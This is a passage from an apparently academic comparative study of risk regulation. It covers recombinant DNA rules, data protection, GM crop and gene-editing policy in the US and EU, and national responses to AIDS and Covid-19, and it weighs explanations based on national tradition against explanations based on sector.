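Britain relaxed its controls mainly by changing official guidance, which sorted experiments into four risk groups. Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group* records that a minister later told Parliament that experts increasingly thought the hazards "though real, are less than had been feared". In 1984 the government replaced GMAG with a committee under the Health and Safety Commission. New regulations in 1989 let industrial users of low-risk organisms report once a year, after the fact, but required ninety days' notice before anyone released a modified organism into the environment. British law therefore covered more activities while requiring less of most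 laboratories.

Walters notes that several other industrialised countries relaxed their rules at about the same time. The simplest explanation is that scientists learned the work was safer than they had feared. No experiment with *E. coli* had caused harm, and American and European scientists met to review the risks together. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 call for a moratorium, co-wrote the proposal in 1981 to make the guidelines voluntary.

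Wright disagrees, arguing in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that governments, companies and scientists settled the matter by pressing their own interests, without resolving the technical problems. She says British policy differed from American policy between 1976 and 1978 because of the unions. After that, she argues, fear of losing the new biotechnology industry to other countries outweighed the unions' reservations.

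These explanations are hard to separate because reassuring evidence and commercial interest emerged in the same few years. Baltimore's change of mind fits both, since scientists stood to gain from looser rules whether or not the evidence justified them. Neither explanation depends on a national tradition. Existing bodies and procedures influenced who made the decisions in each country, but the decisions moved in the same direction.

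### Differences within one country

Benzene and recombinant DNA were both possible threats to American workers in the late 1970s. Benzene led to a fight in the Supreme Court, while recombinant DNA led to guidelines from a committee of experts. A single national style can't easily explain both outcomes. Gary Freeman, whose 1985 article on policy sectors was discussed earlier, would attribute the difference to the issues themselves. Benzene set unions against a large established industry, whereas most gene splicers worked in universities and depended on one agency for funding.

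The fullest evidence for this view comes from Britain. In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin studied nine areas of risk, including dangerous dogs, pesticides in food and released sex offenders. They found wide differences in how the authorities gathered information, set standards and changed people's behaviour. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and can cause lung cancer, was subject to legal duties at work, but in private homes the government mostly offered advice. The gas and the country were the same, so neither the physical hazard nor a national style can explain the contrast. Householders are voters, and they would probably resent an inspector more than employers do.

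However, a study of one country can't show that sectors matter more than nations. Every country might treat radon more leniently in homes than in workplaces, and Britain might still be more lenient than its neighbours in both. Settling the question would require studying the same risks in several countries and comparing how much of the variation is between sectors and how much is between countries.

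### Data protection

*Regulating Privacy* (1992), by Colin Bennett, came closer to testing what tradition affects. It compares how Sweden, the United States, West Germany and Britain dealt with computer files on individuals. All four adopted much the same principles. Organisations should collect only the information they need, use it for the purpose they stated, keep it secure, and let people see and correct their own files. Bennett attributes much of this agreement to contact between experts and to international pressure. Britain, for instance, acted partly because its companies feared that other countries would stop sending them data.

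The four countries enforced these principles in different ways.

| Law | Body | Main instrument |
|---|---|---|
| **Sweden, 1973** | New data inspection board | Licences for computer files |
| **United States, 1974** | Existing: federal agencies and the courts | Duties on agencies, and lawsuits by individuals |
| **West Germany, 1977** | New federal commissioner, alongside other supervisors | Advice and public criticism |
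| **Britain, 1984** | New registrar | Compulsory registration |

The American reliance on lawsuits fits adversarial legalism, and British registration resembles the notification used for gene splicing. But three of the four countries created a new body, so this is one of the rare cases that contradict even the weak claim that existing bodies act first. A new office can still work in a familiar way, as the British registrar seems to have done.

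Chemicals, gene splicing and data protection suggest that a national tradition may shape procedures more than outcomes. Governments borrowed principles and safety levels from each other fairly easily, but they kept different rules on who takes part, who checks and who can sue. Lahusen (2000), in *The Good Government*, finds something similar in environmental policy. Britain, France, Germany and the United States all expanded cooperation between regulators and firms, but each organised it differently.

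Differences in procedure can still affect outcomes. The American privacy law of 1974 covered federal agencies but not most private companies, much as the NIH guidelines did not legally bind companies without federal grants. A person whose private employer kept careless records on them had less protection in the United States than in Sweden, even though both countries accepted the same principles.

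Outcomes can also change quickly while procedures stay much the same. In a later book, Vogel finds that European regulation became stricter than American regulation after about 1990, a shift especially visible in the rules for genetically modified crops.

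## Genetically modified crops and the change in precaution, 1986–2012

The early rules for gene splicing mostly aimed to keep modified organisms inside laboratories. This approach did not work for crops, which grow in open fields and become food for people and animals. By the mid-1980s companies wanted to test genetically modified (GM) plants outdoors, and governments had to decide which laws applied.

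Much depended on how regulators classified the new plants. In 1986 the United States chose product-based regulation, under which officials look at what a thing is and how people will use it, so a GM tomato faces much the same checks as any other tomato. In 1990 the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, chose process-based regulation. Under this approach officials look at how the tomato was made, and genetic modification is enough to bring it under special rules.

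### Product and process

The American policy appears in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), a White House notice with policy statements from five federal agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was responsible for food and medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture for plant pests. The other two dealt with workplace safety and research grants.

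Officials reasoned, according to a later White House paper, that breeders already altered the genes of food plants, for example to make hybrid maize, and that Congress had passed laws for each kind of product. According to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products*, they assumed that the process of modification posed no special risks, so they saw no need for new laws. But Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, pointed out that the existing laws were meant for finished technologies and had little to do with research.

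Tradition alone can't explain why officials chose to rely on old agencies and laws, because the United States had precedents for both approaches. The National Institutes of Health had treated recombinant DNA as a category that needed its own rules since 1976, and the EPA had favoured a process-based policy as late as 1984. Commerce probably mattered. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1986), the White House called the United States the world leader in biotechnology, which it expected to become "a major industrial force".

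Europe's Directive 90/220 created an approval procedure for any GM organism that a company wanted to release or sell. The company applied to one member state. If that state's experts were satisfied, the state sent the file to the European Commission, the Community's executive, and the other members had sixty days to object. If they could not settle their objections, the Commission proposed a decision and national officials voted on it. Once a product was approved, the company could sell it throughout the Community, although any government with grounds to suspect a risk could provisionally ban it at home.

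Some European Community members already had process-based laws or were writing them. Denmark passed one in 1986. In 1989 a German court stopped the chemical company Hoechst from making insulin with modified bacteria because parliament had never authorised the technology. Parliament passed a gene technology law the next year. The Commission wanted common rules partly because differing national laws would obstruct trade, so commercial reasons supported a strict procedure in Europe and a light one in America.

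The labels "product-based" and "process-based" fit the American and European systems imperfectly. The US Department of Agriculture required permits for field trials of plants that contained DNA from a plant pest. Genetic engineers routinely used this DNA, so most GM plants needed a permit because of how they were made. European assessors examined the traits of each plant. The European directive also exempted plants whose genes breeders had altered at random with radiation or chemicals, though these methods can change far more of a plant's DNA than gene splicing does.

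### One soybean in two systems

Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybean, which tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate, went through both systems in the 1990s. Glyphosate kills plants by blocking an enzyme they need to make certain amino acids. Monsanto gave the soybean a bacterial gene for a version of the enzyme that glyphosate doesn't block. A farmer could then spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

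In the United States, the company dealt with three agencies:

- The Department of Agriculture oversaw the field trials. In 1994 it concluded that the soybean was not a plant pest and stopped regulating it.
- The FDA had decided in 1992 to treat GM foods like other foods, which made companies responsible for their safety. Monsanto consulted the agency voluntarily and finished in 1995.
- The EPA had no say over the plant itself, but had to allow farmers to spray glyphosate on it.

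American farmers began planting the soybean commercially in 1996. By 2010, herbicide-tolerant varieties covered more than 90 percent of the country's soybean fields.

In Europe, Monsanto applied through Britain, which supported the application. Other member states objected, but the Commission approved the soybean in April 1996 for import and processing only, without requiring a special label. When the first mixed shipments arrived that autumn, Greenpeace protested at the ports, and over the next few years many supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands. The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In the meantime, it replaced the directive with a stricter one and required companies to label and trace GM food.

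Romania shows how much the rules mattered. Its farmers grew Roundup Ready soybeans from about 1999 and planted more than 100,000 hectares in 2006. They stopped when the country joined the EU in 2007, because the EU had never authorised the crop for cultivation. Neither local growing conditions nor a lack of demand can explain the change, since the same farmers had been growing the crop on the same land the year before.

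Even when a GM crop was approved, farmers did not necessarily grow it. iDNES.cz's *Jednodušší genetické úpravy rostlin dostaly v EU zelenou* reports that Czech farmers began growing an insect-resistant maize in 2005 and later gave it up because of the administrative burden. Meanwhile, European farmers fed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya, and the meat and milk needed no GM label. The two systems therefore differed more in what farmers could grow than in what entered the food chain.

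### How each country tests knowledge

American and European officials had access to the same studies of genetically modified crops. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Sheila Jasanoff compares Britain, Germany and the United States and argues that the public in each country has its own expectations about how experts should prove a claim before the state acts on it. She calls these expectations a country's "civic epistemology".

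According to Jasanoff, Americans trust a claim that has survived open conflict between interested parties, preferably with numbers to support it. The British rely more on the judgement of experienced people with a record of public service, and on evidence that anyone can see. Germans expect representatives of the relevant groups to reason their way to agreement inside an official body. She also thinks Americans worried about the safety of the products, the British about the unpredictable process of modification, and Germans about the whole programme in which the state promoted a technology that would change society.

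Some later events fit this account well. After an American court found in 2007 that the Department of Agriculture had not properly studied the environmental effects of a herbicide-tolerant alfalfa, opponents and Monsanto took their dispute over the planting ban to the Supreme Court. Britain tried a public demonstration, in which researchers sowed more than 200 fields, half of each with a GM crop and half with a conventional one, and counted the weeds and insects. They found less wildlife among the GM beet and oilseed rape, but more among the GM maize.

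Jasanoff's theory of civic epistemology is better at explaining how countries argue than what they decide. Britain and Germany test knowledge in different ways, but they came under the same European directive on crops. In 1990, however, Britain allowed licensed research on human embryos up to fourteen days old, while Germany made such research a crime. Jasanoff discusses embryos as well as crops, so she doesn't claim that a country is cautious about everything, but this variation between technologies makes it hard to predict a country's policy on a new risk from its civic epistemology.

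Timing is also a problem, because expectations about proof presumably change slowly, but GM food went from a specialist subject to a public controversy in Europe within about three years.

### Mad cow disease

In 1986, British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle. It spread mainly through feed containing the remains of infected animals. Ministers repeatedly told the public that British beef was safe. On 20 March 1996, the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of a fatal brain disease, most likely from exposure to BSE. The human disease went on to kill 178 people in Britain.

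The Commission approved Monsanto's soybean two weeks after that announcement, when Europeans were unlikely to trust expert assurances that an unfamiliar food was safe.

BSE changed European institutions. In 1997 the Commission moved its scientific committees on food away from the departments responsible for farming and industry, so that the people assessing a food would not answer to those promoting it. Britain set up a Food Standards Agency in 2000 and abolished its agriculture ministry in 2001. The EU's 2002 food law created the European Food Safety Authority, which now assesses GM crops. The law also allowed temporary restrictions on food when scientists suspect harm but are not certain of it.

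| Response | Body | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| **United States, 1986** | Existing: FDA, EPA and Department of Agriculture | Familiar laws on food, pesticides and plant pests |
| **European Community, 1990** | Mostly existing: national authorities and the Commission | New approval procedure, somewhat like the notification of new chemicals |
| **EU, 2002–2003** | New food safety authority, alongside the Commission | Familiar approval procedure, with new labelling and tracing |

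It is less clear how far BSE explains the resistance to GM crops. It can't explain the 1990 directive, which came six years before the scandal, or the Community's ban on growth hormones in beef in the 1980s. It could explain why approvals stopped in 1998. But Britain suffered most from BSE, and its government generally favoured GM crops. Austria banned a GM maize in 1997, four years before it found its first infected cow. Austrians could still have lost trust by watching Britain, so this evidence weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it.

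Americans also took precautions against BSE by restricting blood donation. In 1999 the FDA told blood banks to turn away anyone who had spent six months or more in Britain between 1980 and 1996. The rule was precautionary, since nobody was yet known to have caught the disease from a transfusion, and hospitals lost many regular donors because of it.

### Did Europe and America change places?

Many people take the history of GM crops as typical. *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) describes the conventional wisdom that Europe regulates uncertain risks early while America waits for evidence of harm.

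Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) finds that Europe became generally stricter than America only after about 1990. Before then, America led in regulating car exhaust and restricting the spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer. Europe was later stricter on GM food, hazardous materials in electronics and, from 2006, industrial chemicals in general. American limits remained tighter in some areas, such as diesel exhaust.

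Two of Vogel's three explanations are public pressure and the preferences of politicians. After BSE and other failures, European voters demanded more protection, while American demand for new rules weakened. Republicans and Democrats both supported many of the early American laws, but from about 1990 Republicans increasingly opposed new ones, just as European governments and the European Parliament were becoming keener on them.

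The remaining explanation is the standard of proof. In America, decisions such as the Supreme Court's benzene ruling of 1980 pushed agencies to show a significant risk before they acted. The EU, by contrast, wrote the precautionary principle into its treaties in 1992, which allowed officials to justify acting on incomplete evidence.

This reversal is a serious problem for any account that relies on fixed traditions. If Americans are traditionally relaxed about risk, their strict laws of the 1970s need a special explanation, and if Europeans are traditionally cautious, so does their earlier leniency. Scholars writing in 1985 and 2005 could each have explained the regulation of their time by "national character", but they would have described opposite characters. None of Vogel's explanations is a fixed tradition, because each describes something that changed within about a decade.

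Traditions may still shape procedures, and a lasting procedure could even help cause a reversal. Americans used the courts in the 1970s to force agencies to act, but the benzene case shows that courts could also stop them. The reversal also fits process sequencing if two decades of strict rules provoked a reaction from American business. And "Europe" was not the same actor throughout, because the EU took over decisions that national governments used to make. These explanations are plausible, but relying on them means abandoning the claim that traditions make some countries precautionary and others not.

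### Counting precaution

Vogel chose famous cases, which make a poor sample. People remember GM food because Europe and America quarrelled over it, while risks that both regulate alike attract little attention. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005) by selecting risks at random.

The researchers first collected every list of risks they could find in English-language studies, 403 lists with 11,992 entries in total. They removed entries about other parts of the world and a few that no government could regulate, such as "friend does not appreciate a gift". After merging duplicates, they had 2,878 distinct risks and drew 100 of them at random.

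Two researchers then looked up the rules on each risk and scored every year from 1970 to 2004. A year counted as +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers couldn't tell. Because a place that regulates first is stricter until the other catches up, the score also reflects who acted earlier. The researchers rated their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 3 and used the ratings to calculate a weighted score.

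The weighted score averaged 0.04 over all risks and years, and the unweighted score averaged −0.02. Neither differed significantly from zero. Both scores were close to zero even for the nine risks in food and agriculture, the category that includes the best-known disputes.

Between the first five years and the last five, the scores shifted slightly toward Europe, by 0.06 when weighted and 0.12 when unweighted. A shift of this size would occur if three to six risks in every hundred switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones and the rest stayed the same. The history varied widely among individual risks.

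| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

Only five of the 21 risks that moved toward Europe made the full reversal that Vogel describes, from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. One risk made the opposite reversal. The overall shift could also be due to chance. If each of the 35 risks that moved were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about three times in ten.

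The study has several limits, most of which Hammitt and colleagues point out themselves:

- The score ignores how much stricter one side was and how much harm the risk does, so a trivial risk counts as much as a deadly one.
- The researchers compared what the rules said and didn't check whether anyone enforced them.
- For 12 of the 33 "equal" risks, they found no rules in either place, so the count exaggerates agreement.
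- Old European rules were harder to find than old American ones, which could make America look stricter in the 1970s and create a shift that never happened.
- The two researchers' scores differed by about 0.1 on average, more than the weighted shift. Both found the same trend, however, so the disagreement affects the level more than the direction.

The researchers looked for the strictest country in Europe on each risk, which might be Sweden for one and Germany for another. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether either country has a consistent regulatory style, but it does count against the idea of a European tradition of precaution and an American tradition of boldness.

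The finding is consistent with Vogel's account of his cases. Precaution may have shifted from the United States to Europe on the risks that voters and politicians argued about, while the regulation of thousands of other risks changed little. Those cases alone don't show that European regulation became more cautious in general.

*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which Wiener and Hammitt edited with Michael Rogers and Peter Sand, added detailed case studies to the counts. Fabry and Garbasso's (2014) summary, which has the same title, reports the book's conclusion that the claim that Europe is more precautionary rests largely on stereotypes. Both sides take precautions occasionally and against selected risks. In their earlier paper, Wiener and Rogers had tested five kinds of explanation for the pattern: the merits of each case, political systems, public perceptions of risk, trade protection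 and legal systems. None was enough alone, and they concluded that the particular risk matters more than the national regime. This is close to the view that the nature of the hazard determines the politics, but it doesn't predict which risk Europe will regulate next.

### Gene editing and Europe's new rules

In the 2010s, new techniques made the choice between regulating the product and regulating the process harder to defend. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, a breeder can change a plant's own genes at a chosen point without adding any from another species. The resulting plant may be identical to one that could have arisen by chance. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GM rules still covered gene-edited plants, even those with a single deliberate change, although plants bred by using radiation to scatter mutations were exempt.

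The European Commission proposed a reform in July 2023, and the Parliament and the member states adopted it as Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, so gene-edited plants remain under the old rules until then. The Commission also has to write the detailed requirements for deciding which plants qualify.

The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains the two categories of plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs). NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the plants are exempt from most GM rules, although their seed must carry an "NGT-1" label and organic farmers may not use them. NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and still need a risk assessment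 and an authorisation, and national governments may ban farmers from growing them. According to Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026), the dividing line is 20 modifications.

In an announcement carried by WAM (*EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, 2026), the Parliament describes the change as a move toward judging plants by their final genetics instead of how they were made. That is nearly the American position of 1986. But the move is only partial. At the Parliament's request, plants edited to tolerate herbicides can't be NGT-1, however small the change, so a gene-edited version of Monsanto's soybean would still need full authorisation. Herbicide-tolerant crops bred conventionally never came under the GM rules, so the method still matters. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in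 the EU*, add that there is no equivalent route for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

Scientists and lawyers disagree about the new dividing line. Detlef Weigel of the Max Planck Institute for Biology told Último Segundo that there is no convincing scientific reason to treat a plant as a classic GM crop if it has no foreign DNA and its changes could have arisen naturally. Gerd Winter, a Bremen law professor, objects that counting changes is misleading because even a small change can have a large effect on the plant. He is right about the biology, but the same is true of natural mutations, which breeders use without comparable assessment. His objection is stronger if editing lets breeders combine changes that would almost never occur together by chance.

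Winter drafted a lawsuit that eight GM-free companies and four farming associations filed in September 2026, according to taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*. They want the EU's General Court to annul the regulation, partly because pollen from unlabelled crops could make them lose their certification. Slovakia has brought its own case, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food. When he announced the case, prime minister Robert Fico argued that there was no proof the plants were safe for people, according to Interia's *Nie wiemy, jaki to może mieć wpływ na ludzi*. The same article quotes the Parliament as saying that the food safety authority and many national academies of science found NGT-1 plants no riskier than conventionally bred ones.

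The lawsuit is an example of path dependence. Europe's labelling rules helped create a market for GM-free food, and companies that serve this market now defend the rules in court. The reform is a case of layering because it adds an exemption but leaves the old GM law in place for everything else. The policy still changed, after England and Argentina had relaxed their rules for gene-edited crops and European farm groups had sought the same.

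## AIDS and Covid-19, 1981–2021

In June 1981, American doctors described the first cases of AIDS, a disease that destroys the immune system. HIV, the virus that causes it, spreads through sex, through blood and from mother to child. A blood test for HIV arrived in 1985, but effective treatment took another decade. Until then, governments could do little except try to change how people behaved.

Baldwin followed his study of cholera, smallpox and syphilis with one book on AIDS and another on Covid-19. He found that countries fought AIDS much as they had fought the earlier diseases, but that they did not obviously repeat their past approaches when Covid-19 arrived in 2020.

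### Old methods for a new virus

Baldwin, in *Disease and Democracy* (2005), compares the United States with several European democracies. All of them could choose between compulsion and persuasion, and the compulsory measures were old ones:

- Doctors reported patients to the authorities by name.
- Officials tested certain groups, such as prisoners, whether or not they agreed.
- Health workers traced patients' sexual partners.
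- Courts confined people who seemed likely to infect others.
- Prosecutors charged people who had exposed a partner to the virus.

Governments that preferred persuasion paid for education and condoms, offered anonymous tests, and expected people to look after themselves and each other.

A *Foreign Affairs* review quoted by the publisher of Baldwin's book says that the United States and Sweden intervened the most, while France and Germany were much more relaxed. Their political reputations would have suggested the reverse. Another review, VoegelinView's *Civil Liberty, Communal Safety*, points out that the United States and Sweden had traditionally protected civil liberties, while France and Germany had more often put the state first. If Baldwin is right, a country's public health tradition can differ from its general political tradition, and the public health tradition mattered more for AIDS.

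Baldwin attributes this continuity to institutional memory in public health. In 1985, for example, Sweden added HIV to its law on infectious diseases, which already covered venereal disease. This put HIV under the same medical officers and courts as syphilis. Medical officers could use the same power to isolate patients, even if they knew nothing about the cholera epidemics of the 1830s.

One of the people Swedish officials isolated was Enhorn, who learned in 1994 that he had HIV and had probably infected another man in 1990. He then missed five appointments in two months. According to the judgment as published by Lexploria, the county medical officer asked a court in February 1995 to confine him to a hospital for up to three months. Health and Human Rights Resource Guide's *Defining the grounds for compulsory isolation of a patient* says the officer needed reasonable cause to think that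 the patient was ignoring instructions and that this created a "manifest risk" of spreading the infection. Enhorn spent about a year and a half in isolation. The Advocate (2005) reported that the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against Sweden because isolation had not been a last resort.

Sweden isolated about 80 people in this way before 2002 and has prosecuted more than 60 since 1987, according to the HIV Justice Network. Medical Xpress (2013) cites a 2010 survey in which Sweden had the world's highest rate of HIV-related convictions, 60 times that of France and 24 times that of the United States. The rate was 6.12 per thousand people with HIV. Sweden had about 6,500 people with the virus, so this meant roughly 40 convictions. Although the rate was far higher than in France, Swedish prosecutors and courts dealt with very few of the country's patients.

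The United States barred foreigners with HIV from 1987 to 2010, and many states required cases to be reported by name or passed criminal laws specific to HIV. But Americans also developed much of the case against compulsion. *Writing the History of Pandemics in the Age of COVID-19* (Colbrook, 2023) summarises the legal historian John Fabian Witt's account, in which activists and public health experts argued that coercion would frighten people away from tests and treatment. Witt also finds that American law has usually been lenient toward middle-class white people in epidemics and much harsher toward immigrants, racial minorities and the poor. Whether the United States was interventionist therefore depends partly on which Americans a historian studies.

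VoegelinView reports that the United States, Sweden, Bavaria and Austria eventually found the old compulsory techniques ineffective and turned to education. In Sweden this change has taken decades. HIV Justice Network's *People living with HIV will no longer have a duty to disclose* describes a government plan to abolish the legal duty to tell sexual partners about an infection, as part of a wider move toward voluntary compliance.

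### The German exception

Most of West Germany chose persuasion in response to AIDS, although Germany's history of compulsory vaccination and treatment might have led it to be strict. VoegelinView lists the country as the only exception to the pattern Baldwin found.

Time's *The AIDS Cops Are Coming* reports that in 1987 Bavaria's cabinet ordered AIDS tests for prostitutes, drug addicts, applicants for government jobs and people from outside the European Community who wanted to live in the state. Police could round up anyone they suspected of carrying the virus. Some critics compared the measures to Nazi pogroms.

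The federal health minister, Rita Süssmuth, preferred education. Tümmers quotes her asking how much personal responsibility politicians believed their fellow citizens could take. That same year, a federal regulation told laboratories to report positive HIV tests without names. But the federal government was itself divided. Deutsche Aidshilfe's newsletter *AIDS-Informationsdienst* (1987) reported that the interior ministry, without informing Süssmuth's ministry, had told border guards they could turn back foreigners they suspected of having HIV. In a November motion to the federal parliament, the Green members Wilms-Kegel, Ebermann and colleagues (1987) asked the government to press Bavaria to withdraw its measures.

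Bavaria relied largely on the federal epidemics law, which the other states had too, so a difference in inherited powers can't explain why Bavaria used them against AIDS and most other states did not. Party politics explains it better, since the main supporters of compulsion belonged to the Christian Social Union, the conservative party that governed Bavaria. The memory of Nazi rule may also have made compulsion unacceptable to many Germans. If so, the past led policy away from the old methods. More than four-fifths of West Germans lived outside Bavaria, so most of the country did not fit the older pattern of compulsion.

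France is also a doubtful fit, because its relaxed policy on AIDS contrasts with its strict quarantines of the 1880s and its long regulation of prostitution. One possible explanation is that the French police had controlled prostitutes but mostly left other patients alone, so France lacked the officials whom Sweden used to trace and isolate ordinary people.

### Why Denmark and Sweden differed

*Problematizations and Path Dependency* (Vallgårda 2007) tests Baldwin's argument by adding Denmark, which his book leaves out. From the early twentieth century until the 1980s, Denmark and Sweden had almost identical laws on infectious and venereal disease, including registration, contact tracing, compulsory treatment and isolation. If those laws determined how a country responded to AIDS, both countries should have used compulsion.

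Denmark and Sweden responded differently to AIDS. In 1987 a large majority in the Danish parliament voted to rely on free will, anonymity and honest information. The following year Denmark abolished its law on venereal diseases, because health officials thought it had no effect and critics said the stigma kept people away from doctors. Sweden banned sauna clubs where men met for sex, whereas Denmark used them to hand out condoms and information. The size of the epidemic can't explain the contrast. Between 1980 and 1987 Denmark registered 239 AIDS patients and Sweden 159, although Sweden had almost twice as many people.

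Vallgårda doubts that cholera could have influenced politicians 150 years later. She suggests tuberculosis as a better comparison, because it was more recent and, like AIDS, often chronic and fatal. Denmark and Sweden had each handled tuberculosis in the opposite way to AIDS. Danish laws of 1905 and 1912 allowed compulsory isolation and treatment. A Swedish law of 1939 required registration and testing but not isolation or treatment, because politicians feared that compulsion would stigmatise patients and help the disease spread. Danish politicians made the same argument about HIV half a century later.

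Vallgårda's own explanation begins with how politicians defined the problem. Danish politicians talked mostly about gay men, whom they trusted to act responsibly. Swedish politicians worried more that drug users and prostitutes would pass the virus to everyone else, although drug users made up only 3 percent of Swedish AIDS cases. They were also already used to using compulsion against the people who worried them most. Sweden had allowed compulsory treatment of alcoholics since 1913 and tightened its rules on addiction in the 1980s, whereas Denmark had abolished compulsory treatment for alcohol and drug abuse in 1976.

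This explanation still relies on tradition, but the tradition comes from drug policy and was in active use when AIDS appeared. Vallgårda thinks politicians probably return to an old approach only if somebody has used it recently. She studied laws and parliamentary debates, which can't show what medical officers remembered, so the kind of memory Baldwin describes could have survived in their offices without anyone mentioning it in a speech. But Danish medical officers had worked under the same kind of law, so if institutional memory made Sweden strict, it should have made Denmark strict too.

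### Baldwin on Covid-19

Covid-19, a respiratory disease caused by a new coronavirus, spread from China to most of the world in early 2020. Baldwin (2021), in *Fighting the First Wave*, sorts responses into three strategies. Some governments tested widely and quarantined infected people and their contacts. Others shut down most of society for a while. A few, including Sweden's, took a hands-off approach, with partial restrictions to slow the virus.

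In the opening chapter, *Science, Politics, and History*, he considers three obvious reasons why countries chose differently and rejects each one:

- **Science.** Researchers everywhere understood the disease in broadly the same way. Their advice still differed, so politicians could pick the advice they liked.
- **Type of government.** Democracies and autocracies each tried all three strategies.
- **Past practice.** Countries did not obviously follow the tactics they had used in earlier epidemics, partly because governments found it harder to compel people than they once had.

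In *The Best Book Written about the Pandemic, So Far*, a review of the book, Kilian (2021) gives China and New Zealand as examples of the first strategy and Brazil and Sweden as examples of the hands-off one. The countries in each pair have very little in common politically or historically.

Baldwin himself attributes a government's response mainly to how firmly it could direct people's lives and how willingly they would obey. He argues that every state had the legal power to be as strict as it wanted, but only some thought they could make radical demands of their citizens. Politicians also feared that a shutdown would cause the poorest people more hardship than they could bear. Governments that had served people well could count on more cooperation, so competence and obedience supported each other.

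This explanation is plausible for countries where the state is weak or people distrust it. It is less helpful for countries like Sweden and New Zealand, where people generally trusted the government and would probably have obeyed strict orders. New Zealand gave such orders, while Sweden mostly gave advice. Trust made both policies possible, so something else must explain the difference. Willingness to obey is also hard to measure before a government asks for anything, so it is easy to infer it afterwards from what happened.

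The explanation also gives tradition a role again. Kilian says that Baldwin returns to "geoepidemiology", which now covers a country's health system, its level of equality, its experience of disease and the historical relationship between rulers and ruled. The concept is now so broad that it can fit almost any response.

Colbrook admires the book's range but finds it already dated. It ends in December 2020, before most people could get a vaccine, and several countries that did badly in the first wave later had some of the highest vaccination rates in the world. He also thinks it has too many anecdotes and too little about how the virus affected racial minorities. The early end date matters little for judging how governments first reacted, but it is a bigger problem for any claim about which governments were competent.

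Baldwin's two verdicts may both be right, because the diseases spread at different speeds. AIDS spread slowly enough for officials to fit it into existing laws, and Sweden could isolate 80 people with what it already had. No country could handle Covid-19 that way once it had thousands of cases a day. The book on AIDS also covers only Western democracies, while the book on Covid-19 covers the world. A pattern that holds among a few similar countries can easily disappear in a larger group.

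### Sweden's reversal

Sweden's response to Covid-19 surprised many observers because the country had, as Kilian puts it, a long history of strict measures against outbreaks. In March 2020 the government moved universities and upper secondary schools online and limited public gatherings to 50 people. Shops, restaurants and schools for younger children stayed open, and the Public Health Agency relied mostly on recommendations. Kilian writes that the agency's chief epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, believed Swedes were responsible people who would do the right thing without threats.

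Denmark, which had rejected compulsion against HIV, announced a national lockdown on 11 March.

| | Denmark | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuberculosis, to 1939** | Compulsory isolation and treatment | Registration and testing only |
| **HIV, 1985–1988** | Education and voluntary testing | Education, with compulsory isolation as a last resort |
| **Covid-19, spring 2020** | National lockdown | Mostly recommendations |

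Denmark was stricter than Sweden against tuberculosis, Sweden was stricter against HIV, and Denmark was stricter again against Covid-19. Three diseases are too few to prove much, but predictions based on the previous disease would have been wrong both times.

Some scholars think Sweden was following a tradition. *Mobilizing Policy (In)Capacity to Fight COVID-19* (Capano, Howlett and colleagues, 2020) summarises a chapter in which Jon Pierre notes that Swedish agencies preferred advice to legislation or coercive rules. The paper links the country's laissez-faire approach to its social values, its preference for nudging people and its decentralised health care. This may well be true, but if Sweden had locked down, scholars could have cited its history of quarantine, compulsory vaccination and forced isolation instead. Showing that a country with two opposing traditions followed one of them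 requires a record of why its officials chose it.

The change was also smaller than it looks. Vallgårda reports that by the late 1980s Swedish politicians already treated education as the main way to fight HIV. A 1988 law kept isolation but prohibited compulsory treatment and removed all penalties. The minister of social affairs said voluntary measures could prevent transmission in all but a very few cases. Tegnell's trust in citizens to act responsibly therefore had a precedent in Swedish public health, though a stricter precedent also existed.

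Swedish law gave the government another reason to start with advice. In early 2020, officials could isolate individuals but had no existing power to shut down the country, so the government needed a new law before it could order people to stay at home. Parliament didn't pass a general pandemic law until January 2021. It could have acted sooner, so Baldwin is right that Sweden could have given itself strict powers.

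Kilian says Baldwin also blames Swedish scientists for distorting data about people who spread the virus without symptoms. If Baldwin is right, a scientific disagreement mattered more in Sweden than his general rejection of science as an explanation would suggest. Advice to stay home when ill does little to keep carriers who feel well from spreading the virus. Kilian calls Sweden's resulting death rate disastrous compared with the rest of the Nordic region, though he was writing in March 2021 and could judge only the first year.

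### South Korea and Taiwan learn from disaster

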